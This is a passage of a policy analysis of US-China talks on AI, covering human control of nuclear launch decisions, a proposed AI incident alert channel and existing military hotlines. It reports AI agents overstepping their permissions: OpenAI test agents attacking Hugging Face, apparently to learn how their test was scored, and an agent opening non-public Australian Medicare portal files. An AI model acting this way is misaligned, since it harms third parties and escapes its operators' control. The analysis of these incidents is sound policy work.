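2. **The drone.** A president orders an uncrewed submarine to attack a naval base. The entrance is blocked, so its software chooses a commercial port nearby.
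3. **The target list.** An AI tool ranks 200 possible targets and recommends 40. Officers look over the list, and the president approves it unchanged.
4. **The warning.** An AI tool reports that missiles will land in 15 minutes. Officers take four minutes to reach and brief the president, and missile crews would need five to carry out an order. That leaves six minutes. The president orders a launch, and the warning turns out to be false.

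| Case | 2024 sentence | Bessent's "without a human being involved" | Draft clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing order | Unclear | Unclear | Forbidden |
| Drone changes target | Unclear | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Target list | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| False warning | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if officers disclose that the warning is unconfirmed |

The standing order shows why the time of the decision matters. A government could say the president made the decision by switching the system on. A critic could answer that human control ended at that point, because nobody judged whether the explosions were real. The Soviet Union built a somewhat similar system, called Perimeter, to make retaliation possible if its leaders were killed, although by most accounts officers in a bunker still had to take the final step.

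The draft forbids the standing order by requiring a person to decide "in light of events at the time". China might object, because a country with a small arsenal has more reason to fear an attack that kills its leaders before they can respond. The words "a person with lawful authority" are meant to make the requirement easier to accept. They would let a government give a general authority in advance, as long as the general then made the decision. Neither country would have to disclose who has that authority.

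In the drone case, a person ordered the use of a nuclear weapon and a machine then changed the target. Bessent's wording would allow this because a human was involved when the operation began. The draft clause would require the drone to wait for new orders or abandon the attack. That would make the drone less useful, so a government planning to build one might resist the clause. Negotiators should learn of that objection during the talks rather than after the drone is at sea.

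None of the three wordings forbids the target list. A negotiator could require "meaningful" human review, but the two governments would then argue over how many minutes or officers that requires. A precise rule, such as requiring officers to draw up a second list without the tool, would reveal how each country plans its strikes. The two sides could more easily compare how they test such tools.

A false warning is the most dangerous case, and the draft only partly deals with it. The president would know that no independent source had confirmed the attack, which is a strong reason to wait. But the president could still launch, and no clause can extend the six minutes available to decide.

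A stricter clause could forbid launching on a warning that only AI supports. The United States would probably refuse, since it keeps the option of firing its land-based missiles before incoming warheads can destroy them. If China accepted the ban and the United States rejected it, the talks would also return to nuclear doctrine. The duty to disclose is more realistic because it applies inside each government and leaves both countries' war plans unchanged.

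Negotiators should settle the Chinese and English texts together. HK01 translated Bessent's "involved" as 參與, meaning "take part", but Xi used 控制, meaning "control". If the English text said "involved" and the Chinese text said "control", each government could later cite the version that suited it.

### Positions at the United Nations and in US law

The United States and China have each co-sponsored the other's UN General Assembly resolution on AI, according to the 2024 White House readout. Those resolutions concerned safe AI and help for developing countries, not nuclear command.

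The United States has since become more opposed to international rules. On 22 September 2026, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI", according to The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026). Xi made his remark about human control in Washington two days later. China prefers to work through the United Nations and has proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation.

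A clause on human control is therefore more likely to succeed if it is bilateral and neither creates a new institution nor refers to UN rules. Trump was willing to discuss limits with Xi in Shenzhen two months after condemning global limits. China accepted Biden's sentence on nuclear weapons after not endorsing the Seoul text. Other countries could endorse the wording later.

The US defence authorisation act that Biden signed in December 2024 already includes a related statement of policy, which says that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear use. The statement sets no penalty. It deals mainly with carrying out a decision and protecting the messages that convey it, so it would not stop a president from relying on an AI warning.

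In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" covers the warning and advice that the 2024 sentence leaves out. American negotiators could offer China this word, which their own government has already used, though a later administration is free to abandon a policy review.

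Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced two bills in June 2026 that would set broader rules for military AI (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*, The Epoch Times). They are meant to preserve human judgment and accountability as the armed forces adopt AI, and to keep service members' skills from fading. Neither had passed by late November. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command that would expand the use of AI and drones. An oral understanding with China would give the command's officers little guidance on which actions are "major".

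### Is a pledge worth having if nobody can check it?

Sceptics can point out that neither government could tell whether the other had kept its word. An inspector can count missile silos, but a computer in a command bunker looks the same whether it advises an officer or replaces him. Even if China let Americans examine its software, it could install a different version the next day. A country could also claim that a human was in control when the officer in charge simply approved whatever the machine recommended.

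Sullivan's remarks strengthen the objection, because if neither government was about to hand its nuclear weapons to AI, the 2024 sentence may have changed nothing. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* noted at the time that it was unclear whether more talks or action would follow. Eighteen months later, little further cooperation had followed, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*.

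But cheating matters less here than it would under a limit on warheads. If the United States destroyed 2,000 weapons while China secretly kept building, complying would leave the United States worse off. Keeping a person in charge of its launch orders would still be right even if China did not, because that person protects Americans from an accidental war. Each government can therefore safely keep this promise without knowing whether the other has.

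A pledge can also set a standard for a government's own rules. An American officer who reviews a new warning system can ask whether it meets the commitment, and Congress can ask the Pentagon the same question. This works only if the wording is precise enough that some systems would not meet it. The draft clause would give a reviewer grounds to reject the drone in the second case, while "human involvement" would not. The effect is likely to be weaker in China, where no independent legislature or court can hold the PLA to a promise. Officers there could still apply the pledge if Xi made it an order.

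Supporters add that the 2024 sentence showed agreement was possible. Sullivan called it a foundation for further work but said he had no assurance that Trump would carry it forward. The AI dialogue lapsed the following year. The best evidence that the principle survived is Bessent's claim that Trump and Xi endorsed a wider version of it. That claim would be much stronger evidence if it appeared in a text from both governments.

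The United States should accept a pledge it cannot check, but it should not make concessions to get one. Easing chip controls or delaying an arms sale in return for the 2024 sentence would trade something concrete for a practice China probably follows already. The duty to disclose unconfirmed warnings would be worth more effort, since it might require both countries to change how their officers report an attack.

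## Setting up a channel for AI incidents

The United States and China have agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents, but neither government has said publicly which incidents count, who would send a warning or how soon. Washington and Moscow settled similar questions about missile launches in the late 1980s by staffing two offices that exchange standard messages. That model needs a large change for AI, because the speed of a warning would depend on how quickly companies report incidents to their own governments. A government knows when it is about to test a missile, but in two AI incidents in the summer of 2026, a private company held the key evidence.

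### How the agreement came about

Bessent was already leading the American side in early May 2026, before Trump's visit to Beijing. Mint's *US and China pursue guardrails to stop AI rivalry* reported at the time that the two governments were considering regular talks on AI models that behave unexpectedly, autonomous military systems and attacks by non-state groups using open-source tools. Beijing had not yet named a counterpart, but Liao Min, a vice finance minister, was involved in the early contacts.

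Chinese officials may not have liked Bessent's reasons for talking. He said in May that he did not think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were leading the race. According to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, he added that Washington would "put in U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and then take them to the rest of the world. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably expect Washington to present reporting rules it had already written.

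The US proposed a warning system on 20 September, when Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes the system as a way to give notice of AI incidents that affect national security. Bessent said the aim was "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), the Americans kept export controls on chips out of the proposal, and Beijing had not said by the next day whether it would accept. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua's report on the meeting, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), had one sentence on AI and did not mention warnings.

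Five days later the White House announced that both countries had agreed to the channel. The speed may explain why the announcement contains so little detail.

ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which differ in only a few words. The White House text covers "SI incidents" and the Chinese text covers "AI incidents", so an accident with an older system might fall under only the Chinese text. The White House promised the next exchange "by" November, and Beijing "in" November. War on the Rocks quotes a separate Chinese account of the presidents' meeting, which adds that the two countries can jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI.

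The governments also seem to count the meetings differently. China counts the September talks as the first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, but Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* says the American administration plans "inaugural" talks in November.

They disagree more seriously about where the dialogue should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (reported in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said that the dialogue was an important pathway for global AI governance and that the United Nations should have a central role in it. A channel for messages between the two governments, with no reporting to anyone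 else, would suit Washington. Beijing could accept it too, as long as other countries were free to copy the format.

### What exists so far

Bessent said in his 10 November speech that both governments had already agreed to set up a direct line for reporting serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026), a report on the Phoenix television group's website, describes the channel as one the United States still hoped to build with China. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner and called for more cooperation on trade, technology and culture, according to the Phoenix report, which does not quote him on the channel.

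A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the two governments still had not published rules for the channel. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* listed better communication on AI risks among the results of their earlier meetings but did not report that a channel had opened. As far as the public record shows, the two governments have promised the channel but not opened it.

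The delay is not yet a sign of failure. The Board of Trade that the presidents agreed on at their May summit first met six months later, on 13 November. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the agreement on Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in September 1987 and opened them the following April. At the same pace, the AI channel would open in about April 2027. If neither government has named an office by then, there will be more reason to doubt that both want the channel.

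### Earlier channels for sending notices

The American risk reduction centre is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the defence ministry. Officers staff both around the clock and exchange notices in agreed formats, so nobody has to translate unfamiliar prose in a hurry. Under a 1988 agreement, for example, each country gives at least 24 hours' notice of a planned launch of a long-range ballistic missile and says where it will take off and come down. Most of this traffic is routine, but it is useful because regular use shows the officers that the link works.

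In June 2013 Obama and Putin extended the arrangement to cyber incidents. If officials in either country saw an intrusion that seemed to come from the other, they could ask about it through the duty officers at the centres. The two presidents also arranged for their countries' computer emergency teams to share technical information about malicious software, and set up a phone line between a White House cybersecurity official and a senior official of Russia's Security Council.

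In the best-known use of the cyber arrangement, the United States sent Russia a warning about election interference through the centres on 31 October 2016, eight days before the vote and more than three weeks after Washington had publicly accused Russia. The link could deliver a message within minutes, so the delay came from officials deciding what to say. The warning reached Russian officials, but Russia denied interfering, and the channel could not make the two governments agree on what had happened.

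The United States and China have tried a cyber hotline of their own. In September 2015, Obama and Xi agreed that each government would respond promptly when the other asked for help with malicious cyber activity, and that officials could use a hotline if those requests ran into trouble. The hotline took about another year to set up, and it is not publicly known to have ended any serious incident.

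At the same summit, the two presidents promised that their governments would not hack to steal trade secrets for their companies. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former American diplomat, calls that promise short-lived and unenforceable. Kimmel points out that it depended on a government's "intent", which neither side trusts the other to judge.

Bessent's channel differs from these cyber arrangements because he wants each government to report incidents involving its own models. The closest precedent is a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately about an accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and could lead to nuclear war. Admitting an accident is awkward, but it is less likely to start a quarrel than accusing the other side of an attack.

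### Which incidents to report

The simplest rule would follow Bessent's wording and cover only accidents with the sender's own models. The sender has the best access to the evidence and does not have to accuse anyone. But this rule would leave out attacks by criminals who download an openly available model and run it on their own computers, where its developer cannot see what they do. Mint's sources said in May that both governments were worried about such attacks.

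Another approach is to list dangerous kinds of behaviour. Yeni Şafak reports that Bessent wants to discuss how to respond to AI agents that nobody can control, and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. Such a list would cover what the two governments fear most, but it would also lead to arguments about whether an agent was beyond control or had only followed a careless instruction.

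A definition based on effects would avoid most of those arguments and the trouble over "intent" that Kimmel describes. Officials would ask whether an AI system had entered, damaged or disabled something it had no permission to touch, whatever the reason. The two governments should also say openly that the channel does not cover spying, since neither will report its own intelligence operations.

The United States and China would then have to decide how serious an incident must be before they report it. A low threshold would give officers on both sides regular practice, but they could miss an urgent report among minor ones, and companies would object to reporting every failed test. With a high threshold, officers might first use the channel during an emergency.

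Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, prefers to compare AI risk to disease. Negotiators could borrow a threshold test that health officials already have. Under the International Health Regulations, a government asks whether an outbreak is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread to other countries and whether it could lead to limits on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of its assessment.

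An invented version for AI could use these questions:

1. Did an AI system enter, damage or disable something outside its operator's control?
2. Could the other government mistake the event for a deliberate attack on it?
3. Is the event still going on, or could it easily happen again?
4. Does it affect military networks, power, water, hospitals or access to biological weapons?

An event would require a notice if it received two yes answers or if it affected nuclear command and control. Officials could report lesser events in a written summary for the next session of the dialogue, which would give both offices some practice without causing alarm.

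This test still depends on honest answers from a government that has a reason to hide the incident. The health rules have the same weakness, and governments have sometimes reported outbreaks late because they feared the effect on trade. But with four written questions, the other government could at least ask later which ones had been answered "no", and why.

### Who sends the notice, and how soon

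Bessent and He run the dialogue and have direct access to their presidents, so they are the obvious people to agree on the channel's rules. But they are a poor choice to receive warnings, which could come at any hour. If the channel ran through their offices, a tariff dispute could also leave a message unanswered.

Foreign ministries are used to sending formal messages, and the State Department already has a risk reduction centre staffed around the clock. But relying on diplomats alone has drawbacks. Rush Doshi, who led the Biden administration's negotiations on the earlier AI dialogue, told Mint that Beijing had limited the talks by giving the lead to its foreign ministry instead of a technical body. National cybersecurity agencies would understand an incident better, but they could not credibly promise that no other part of their government was behind it.

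The United States could use the existing centre to send and receive notices, cybersecurity specialists to write their technical part, and Bessent's office to handle political questions. China would choose its own equivalents. Washington mainly needs a named Chinese office that answers at any hour and can reach a senior official quickly.

The two sides need to agree on when the time limit for reporting an incident starts. The best starting point is the moment a government learns of the incident. If the limit ran from the incident itself, a government could break the rule before it knew anything had happened. If it ran from when investigators identified the cause, the first notice could arrive weeks late. A government could send a first notice within 24 hours of learning of the incident, even if it could report only that the cause was unknown, and a fuller one two days later.

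This still leaves out the time a company takes to tell its government. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Those reports go to state officials, who would not be the ones to notify Beijing. China's rules require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. Beijing may therefore learn of a domestic accident much sooner than Washington would.

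The governments could also give notice before a risky test, as they do before a missile launch. If a company planned to test how well its agents could attack computer networks, a notice would make a stray agent less alarming. But it would also reveal to a rival what the company was working on and when, so advance notice is better discussed after the channel has worked for ordinary accidents.

### What the message says, and how to know it is real

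A useful first notice would be short. It would give the time of the event, the systems affected, whether the event was continuing, the suspected source and how confident the sender was. It would also include whether the sender's government had directed the activity, what the recipient should check and when to expect the next message.

The sender should leave out how the AI system got in. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, thinks cooperation could begin with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes. Most first notices would need only the address of an affected system and the dates to search in its records.

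The two sides should agree on the form in English and Chinese before they need it. Words that express confidence need particular care. If an American official writes "likely" and the translator chooses a word closer to "certainly", the recipient may mistake a guess for an admission. The form could offer a fixed list, such as "possible", "likely" and "confirmed", with an agreed Chinese term for each.

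An AI channel also has to guard against AI forgeries. A caller could use AI to imitate an official's voice and give a false warning, so notices should be written, as messages on the 1963 hotline were. Email is too easy to forge or break into. A dedicated encrypted link is safer, especially if diplomats exchange the encryption keys in person. For the most serious notices, the recipient could also call a known officer on a separate line and ask for the message's reference number.

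A short test message every day would show that the equipment worked and that somebody was there. This would partly answer Doshi's main worry, that Chinese officials may not use a hotline at all, since they have left military calls unanswered in earlier crises. A written notice also depends less on their cooperation than a phone call does, because the information arrives even if nobody in Beijing wants to talk.

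### Whether a notice can be used to assign blame

If either government can use a notice against the sender, lawyers will advise against sending one. China has a particular reason to worry. If it reported that a Chinese company's model had escaped from a test, American officials could cite the report as grounds for sanctions on the company or tighter chip controls, even though Washington kept chip controls out of the original proposal. American companies would fear lawsuits, bad publicity and Chinese restrictions on their business.

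Complete immunity would go too far because it would let a careless company escape responsibility by reporting first. Neither government could promise that victims would give up their legal claims, either. A narrower rule would keep the message from being used as evidence but leave the facts open to investigation. American law has a similar rule for air accidents. Parties to a damages suit cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report as evidence, but they can prove the same facts from other sources.

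The two governments could agree that a notice sent through the AI channel is not an admission of fault, that the recipient will not publish it without permission, and that neither side will cite it as grounds for sanctions. Nobody could enforce these terms, but Washington would have some reason to keep them, because if it broke them once it would probably receive no more notices.

### Hugging Face, 11 to 20 July

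Hugging Face is an American company whose website hosts AI models, including many from Chinese companies, for anyone to download. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the company. According to OpenAI's August technical report on the incident, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were the likely source.

The table sets out what Washington could have told Beijing on each date, if the companies had passed on what they knew at once.

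| Date | State of knowledge | Possible notice to Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The attack is under way and its source is unknown | None, or a question about whether China has seen similar activity |
| 16 July | Hugging Face has disclosed the attack | A website that Chinese companies use has been attacked; the source is unknown, and this is not an accusation |
| 20 July | OpenAI considers its own agents the likely source | The likely source is an American company's test; the government did not direct it |
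| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their findings | The confirmed cause, the scale and what the company has changed |

The attack would meet the invented test's threshold. An AI system had entered something its operator did not control, and the attack could have happened again until OpenAI identified and contained the agents. A Chinese company that found signs of tampering with its account might also have suspected American intelligence.

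The notice of 16 July would have been the hardest to write and perhaps the most useful. For four days, the public knew about the attack but not who was behind it. In a tense month, American and Chinese officials might have suspected each other's governments. A notice that accused nobody would have given both governments a reason to wait for evidence.

On 20 July the notice could have read as follows:

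> Event: unauthorised access to Hugging Face's systems, 11–13 July. Status: the company responsible is containing it. Source: AI agents in a test by an American company. Confidence: likely. Government direction: none. Action for recipient: ask companies with accounts on the site to check for changes since 11 July. Next message: within 48 hours.

A rule that required notice only once the cause was known would have kept Beijing waiting for nine days after the attack began, and longer if OpenAI had not told Washington immediately.

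The form needs room for corrections because some facts emerge only weeks later. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on 26 August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. A notice sent on 20 July could not have included those details, and a sender who guessed at the number or the motive would have had to retract the guess.

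### The Australian portal, 18 June to 10 September

The other incident was less damaging but stayed hidden for longer. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal for statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said this happened during internal training and evaluation, and that it had no evidence of access to individual patients' records. The Australian government was told on 10 September, 84 days after the incident.

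Washington would have had little reason to notify Beijing on any of those days. The agent had entered a system without permission, but the system was not Chinese, and China was unlikely to mistake the event for an attack on itself. Australia needed the warning. If its security agencies had found the intrusion first, they might have suspected a foreign government, and a channel between Washington and Beijing would not have corrected that suspicion. The United States needs a rule that it will first notify whichever country is affected.

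The case would be more worrying if the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry. The following dates assume that OpenAI discovered the problem on the day it happened, but it may have discovered it later.

- On 18 June, a notice could have said that an American company's model had opened non-public files, that the company had stopped the test and that no government had directed it. It could not yet have said which files were involved.
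- With a 15-day limit on company reports, Washington would have heard by 3 July and Beijing by 4 July. The notice could have listed the files and offered to preserve the company's records.
- On 10 September, a notice could have given a full account, but Chinese investigators would have had 84 days to find the intrusion and draw their own conclusions.

If those investigators had traced the activity to American servers in July, espionage would have been the natural explanation. A September notice calling it an accident would then have looked like an excuse. The same notice sent on 18 June would have been much easier to believe, because the United States would have volunteered it before anyone complained.

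### How the channel could fail

Both incidents suggest that the channel is most likely to fail because companies report late. A company that finds its AI agent inside somebody else's network has to investigate, call its lawyers and decide whom to tell, and Washington cannot pass on a warning until it receives one. A federal rule requiring companies to report any AI activity that reaches a foreign network within a day or two would improve the channel more than better equipment would. Early reports will often be wrong, and companies may object to the rule for that reason, but the form allows them to list the cause as unknown.

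Slow attribution is harder to fix. OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face attack ended to connect it with its own agents, even though it could examine its own records. Investigators looking for a criminal who had used a downloaded model might never find the source. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries lack shared criteria for notifying each other and a common understanding of how to respond, so one could misread a technical event as an attack. During an investigation, the channel can reduce that danger only by letting each side tell the other what it does not know.

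A notice can also reveal a weakness. If the United States reports that an agent got out of a test, Chinese intelligence learns that the company's safeguards failed and may look for the same gap. Leaving out how the agent escaped helps, but knowing that it escaped is still useful to the other side. China would face the same risk and might also reveal how capable its models had become. Each government has to weigh this against the chance that the other will discover the intrusion anyway, since staying silent protects very little when discovery is likely.

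The most troubling possibility is that a government that had deliberately broken into a network could use the official channel to blame a runaway AI agent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the intrusions China traces to the United States are accidents and half are deliberate. The United States reports 80% of the accidents and falsely reports 20% of the deliberate intrusions as accidents. When a notice arrives, the chance that the event was an accident rises from 50% to 80%. If the United States disguised 80% of its deliberate intrusions this way, the chance would stay at 50%, and China would learn nothing from the notice.

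When China receives a US notice, it should therefore investigate before it retaliates, and keep its defences up in the meantime. It could ask for evidence that would be hard to invent quickly, such as company records that match the traces on China's network. The United States should treat Chinese notices the same way.

Having a channel also has a drawback. Using the same numbers, if no notice arrives, the chance that the intrusion was an accident falls from 50% to 20%, because an honest government would probably have reported an accident. Without a channel, silence would not change the estimate. An accident that a company conceals for 84 days could therefore look more like an attack once the channel is open, which is a strong reason for Washington to require prompt reports from American companies before the channel opens.

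## Which military channels exist and how they have performed

If an AI fault made a naval drone ram a warship, officers would probably turn to the channels the two militaries already have. Those channels work reasonably well for reviewing past encounters between ships and aircraft but have worked badly in emergencies. Chinese officials were slow to take American calls after a mid-air collision in 2001, and China refused a call during the 2023 balloon incident. The two militaries have since restored most of the contacts China cut in 2022, but they have not finished a memorandum on how to communicate in a crisis.

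### What each channel is for

| Arrangement | Who takes part | Purpose | Basis | Latest known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maritime consultations | Generals and admirals once a year, with working groups of officers | Review encounters at sea and in the air | 1998 agreement | November 2026, Shanghai |
| Defence telephone link | Defence ministers and other senior officials | Urgent calls and notice of a crisis | 2008 agreement, with a 2015 annex on crises | Not known |
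| Crisis working group | A senior Pentagon civilian and a PLA senior colonel | Discuss how to prevent and manage crises | No public founding text known | November 2026, Washington |
| Theatre commanders' talks | The US commander in the Pacific and heads of PLA regional commands | Link the officers who would direct operations | Leaders agreed to resume them in November 2023 | Around 1 September 2026, Canada |
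| Defence policy talks | Officials of the two defence ministries | Discuss policy and review the year's calls | No public founding text known | December 2025, Washington |
| Joint staff dialogue | Three-star officers | Reduce the risk of miscalculation | 2017 agreement | Not known |
| Rules of behaviour | Crews of ships and aircraft | Keep encounters safe | 2014 memorandum, with air rules added in 2015 | Reviewed in November 2026 |

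The two defence ministers signed the maritime agreement in January 1998. World Journal's *與川習會同時 美中兩軍上海會晤 磋商海空相遇準則* (2026) describes it as the first confidence-building measure between the two armed forces. Officers normally meet under the agreement twice a year to review recent encounters. Because these meetings are scheduled in advance, officers cannot use them to pass messages while an incident is under way.

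The agreement also leaves out many of the vessels most likely to be involved. China often sends its coast guard and maritime militia, a force of fishing boats and their crews, to press its claims at sea. Pacific Forum (2021), an American research institute, found that Beijing had shown little willingness to include these forces in the arrangements because it wanted to remain free to use them. American coast guard officers attended the latest meeting in Shanghai, but China did not disclose who was in its delegation.

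The defence telephone link is the channel most clearly meant for emergencies. Under the 2015 annex, published by the Department of Defense, the two ministries can use it to notify each other of a military crisis and should consider non-secure means if it is unavailable. They should also review its use, including every proposed call, at the annual defence policy talks, where American officials could ask about any call that China had refused. The two foreign ministers announced a separate link for political leaders in April 1998, according to War on the Rocks.

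The crisis working group is a committee, so it cannot replace a phone line. It first met by video on 28 and 29 October 2020. According to a Pentagon statement republished by Defense-Aerospace, the two sides agreed that they needed ways to communicate promptly during a crisis and to assess the crisis afterwards. The Pentagon calls the group's meetings annual, but the one in November 2026 was only the fourth in six years.

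In 2017 the top U.S. and Chinese officers signed an agreement on a joint staff dialogue between their headquarters. American staff officers quoted by U.S. Pacific Command said direct contact between three-star officers would lower the risk of miscalculation. The Chinese signatory, General Fang Fenghui, lost his post within weeks and later went to prison for corruption. The agreement remained, but the American officers had to start again with his successor.

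The rules of behaviour apply to crews rather than headquarters. Presidents Obama and Xi had discussed the need for them in June 2013, according to the Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014). Crews should identify themselves, keep a safe distance and avoid simulating an attack, for example by aiming a weapon at the other ship. The rules for aircraft, added in 2015, also discourage rude gestures between pilots.

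A separate 2014 memorandum covers notice of major military activities. The Department of Defense text provides for voluntary briefings on defence white papers, strategy documents and important speeches. These briefings could help each side understand the other's policy, but a ship's captain could not use them to predict what an approaching aircraft would do.

Doshi (2020) judged that most US-China arrangements were much weaker than the US-Soviet ones they copied. He considered the maritime agreement and the rules of behaviour less binding, less detailed and less effective than the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. He also noted that the US and China had nothing like the 1989 US-Soviet agreement on dangerous military activities, in which commanders on both sides undertook to reduce the risk of an unintended war. The activities it covered included interference with command and control networks,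 which the US-China encounter rules do not address.

### The 2001 collision

On 1 April 2001, an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided about 110 kilometres from the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died. The damaged EP-3 landed on Hainan without permission, and China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. Each government blamed the other's pilot.

The maritime agreement was three years old and the leaders' link had existed since 1998, but Washington did not get a quick answer through either. American diplomats and officers spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who could tell them what had happened to the crew. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who had commanded US forces in the Pacific and knew senior PLA officers, but his personal contacts did not solve the problem either.

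Diplomats ended the detention by agreeing on a letter in which the United States said it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the unauthorised landing. The maritime consultations had no part in getting the crew home. The two militaries used the maritime agreement to discuss the collision at a special session in Guam that September, five months after it happened. This sequence is typical of the consultations.

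The 2001 episode shows that an agreement to consult on safety does not guarantee that anyone will answer the phone. It cannot show how the defence telephone link or the rules of behaviour would have performed, because neither existed yet.

### What China cut in August 2022

Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in early August 2022. China responded by holding large military exercises around the island and halting three kinds of military contact with the US: calls between theatre commanders, meetings to coordinate defence policy, and meetings on maritime safety (South China Morning Post, *Xi-Biden talks help restore US-China defence dialogues*, 2023).

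Some later reports describe a wider break. Firstpost writes that Beijing cut off all military dialogues, and UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* says that it suspended a hotline. But Robertson (2024), in *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks*, reports that US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin spoke with his Chinese counterpart in late 2022, after the cut-off. Contact between the ministers therefore continued at first, and Robertson's description, that China ended "most" military talks, fits the evidence better.

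| Contact | August 2022 | First known use after November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Theatre commanders' calls | Cut | September 2024 |
| Defence policy talks | Cut | January 2024 |
| Maritime consultations | Cut | April 2024 |
| Defence ministers' conversations | Not cut, but none from late 2022 to April 2024 | April 2024 |
| Rules of behaviour | Remained in force | Reviewed when the maritime meetings resumed |

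The cuts also weakened the arrangements that China left formally in place, because both sides lost the meetings they used to maintain them. Officers review the rules of behaviour at the maritime consultations, so without those meetings the commanders of American pilots had no regular forum for complaining about violations. The yearly review of the telephone link is part of the policy talks, which China had also stopped.

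China closed channels that would have been useful during its own exercises, when many ships and aircraft were operating close together. The US-China consultations had existed for 24 years by 2022, but they lacked the protection from politics that kept the US-Soviet naval review going in 1980.

### The balloon and the return to talks

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off the coast of South Carolina after it had crossed the United States. Washington said it was a surveillance balloon, while Beijing said it was a civilian airship blown off course. Austin asked for a secure call with Defence Minister Wei Fenghe right after the shootdown. China declined and later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

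The balloon incident was a fairer test of the telephone link than 2001. The equipment was available and the right person called, but the other minister would not speak to him. The refusal did little harm because the balloon had no crew and neither military was preparing to fight. A refusal would be far more dangerous if each side had ships at sea and did not know whether the other meant to fire.

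Contact between the ministers stayed frozen for more than a year. Li Shangfu, who succeeded Wei, was under American sanctions for buying Russian weapons, and China said he would not talk to Austin until Washington lifted them. When the two men met at a conference in Singapore in 2023, they only shook hands. Admiral Dong Jun soon replaced Li.

At their November 2023 summit in California, Biden and Xi agreed to resume military talks. The two countries' top officers spoke in December, defence officials held policy talks in January, and naval and air officers met in early April. Austin and Dong spoke on 16 April, five months after the summit. An American defence official told reporters that China was "not asking us for anything in return for holding the exchanges", and that the United States was not offering anything either.

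Talks between theatre commanders took the longest to arrange. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Pacific, held a video call in September 2024 with General Wu Yanan of the PLA's Southern Theatre Command, which covers the South China Sea. In November 2024, Chinese defence minister Dong Jun declined to meet US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin. Robertson (2024), in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*, described this as the first breakdown in a year.

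Lower-level contact continued this time. UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* reports that the maritime meetings have taken place twice a year since April 2024. In 2022, by contrast, China stopped the maritime meetings but let its defence minister talk to Austin. American planners therefore cannot assume that a particular level of contact, senior or junior, will survive the next dispute.

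### What the intercept counts show

In an intercept, a fighter flies up to a foreign aircraft to identify or escort it. This is normal and legal in international airspace, but it becomes dangerous if the fighter comes too close, cuts across the other plane's path or releases flares in front of it. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft since autumn 2021, more than in the previous ten years. It counted nearly 300 when it included intercepts of other countries' aircraft.

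After the November 2023 summit, American officials said that China had stopped behaving unsafely around US forces. Only three weeks before the summit, a Chinese fighter had flown within a few metres of an American B-52 bomber at night over the South China Sea.

No matching Pentagon count is known for the period since the summit, but a rough calculation suggests that the improvement was real. The earlier figure averages about seven or eight risky intercepts a month. At that rate, about 37 would have occurred between the summit and Austin's call with Dong the following April. Even if "stopped" was an exaggeration and a few did occur, chance would not easily explain such a large drop.

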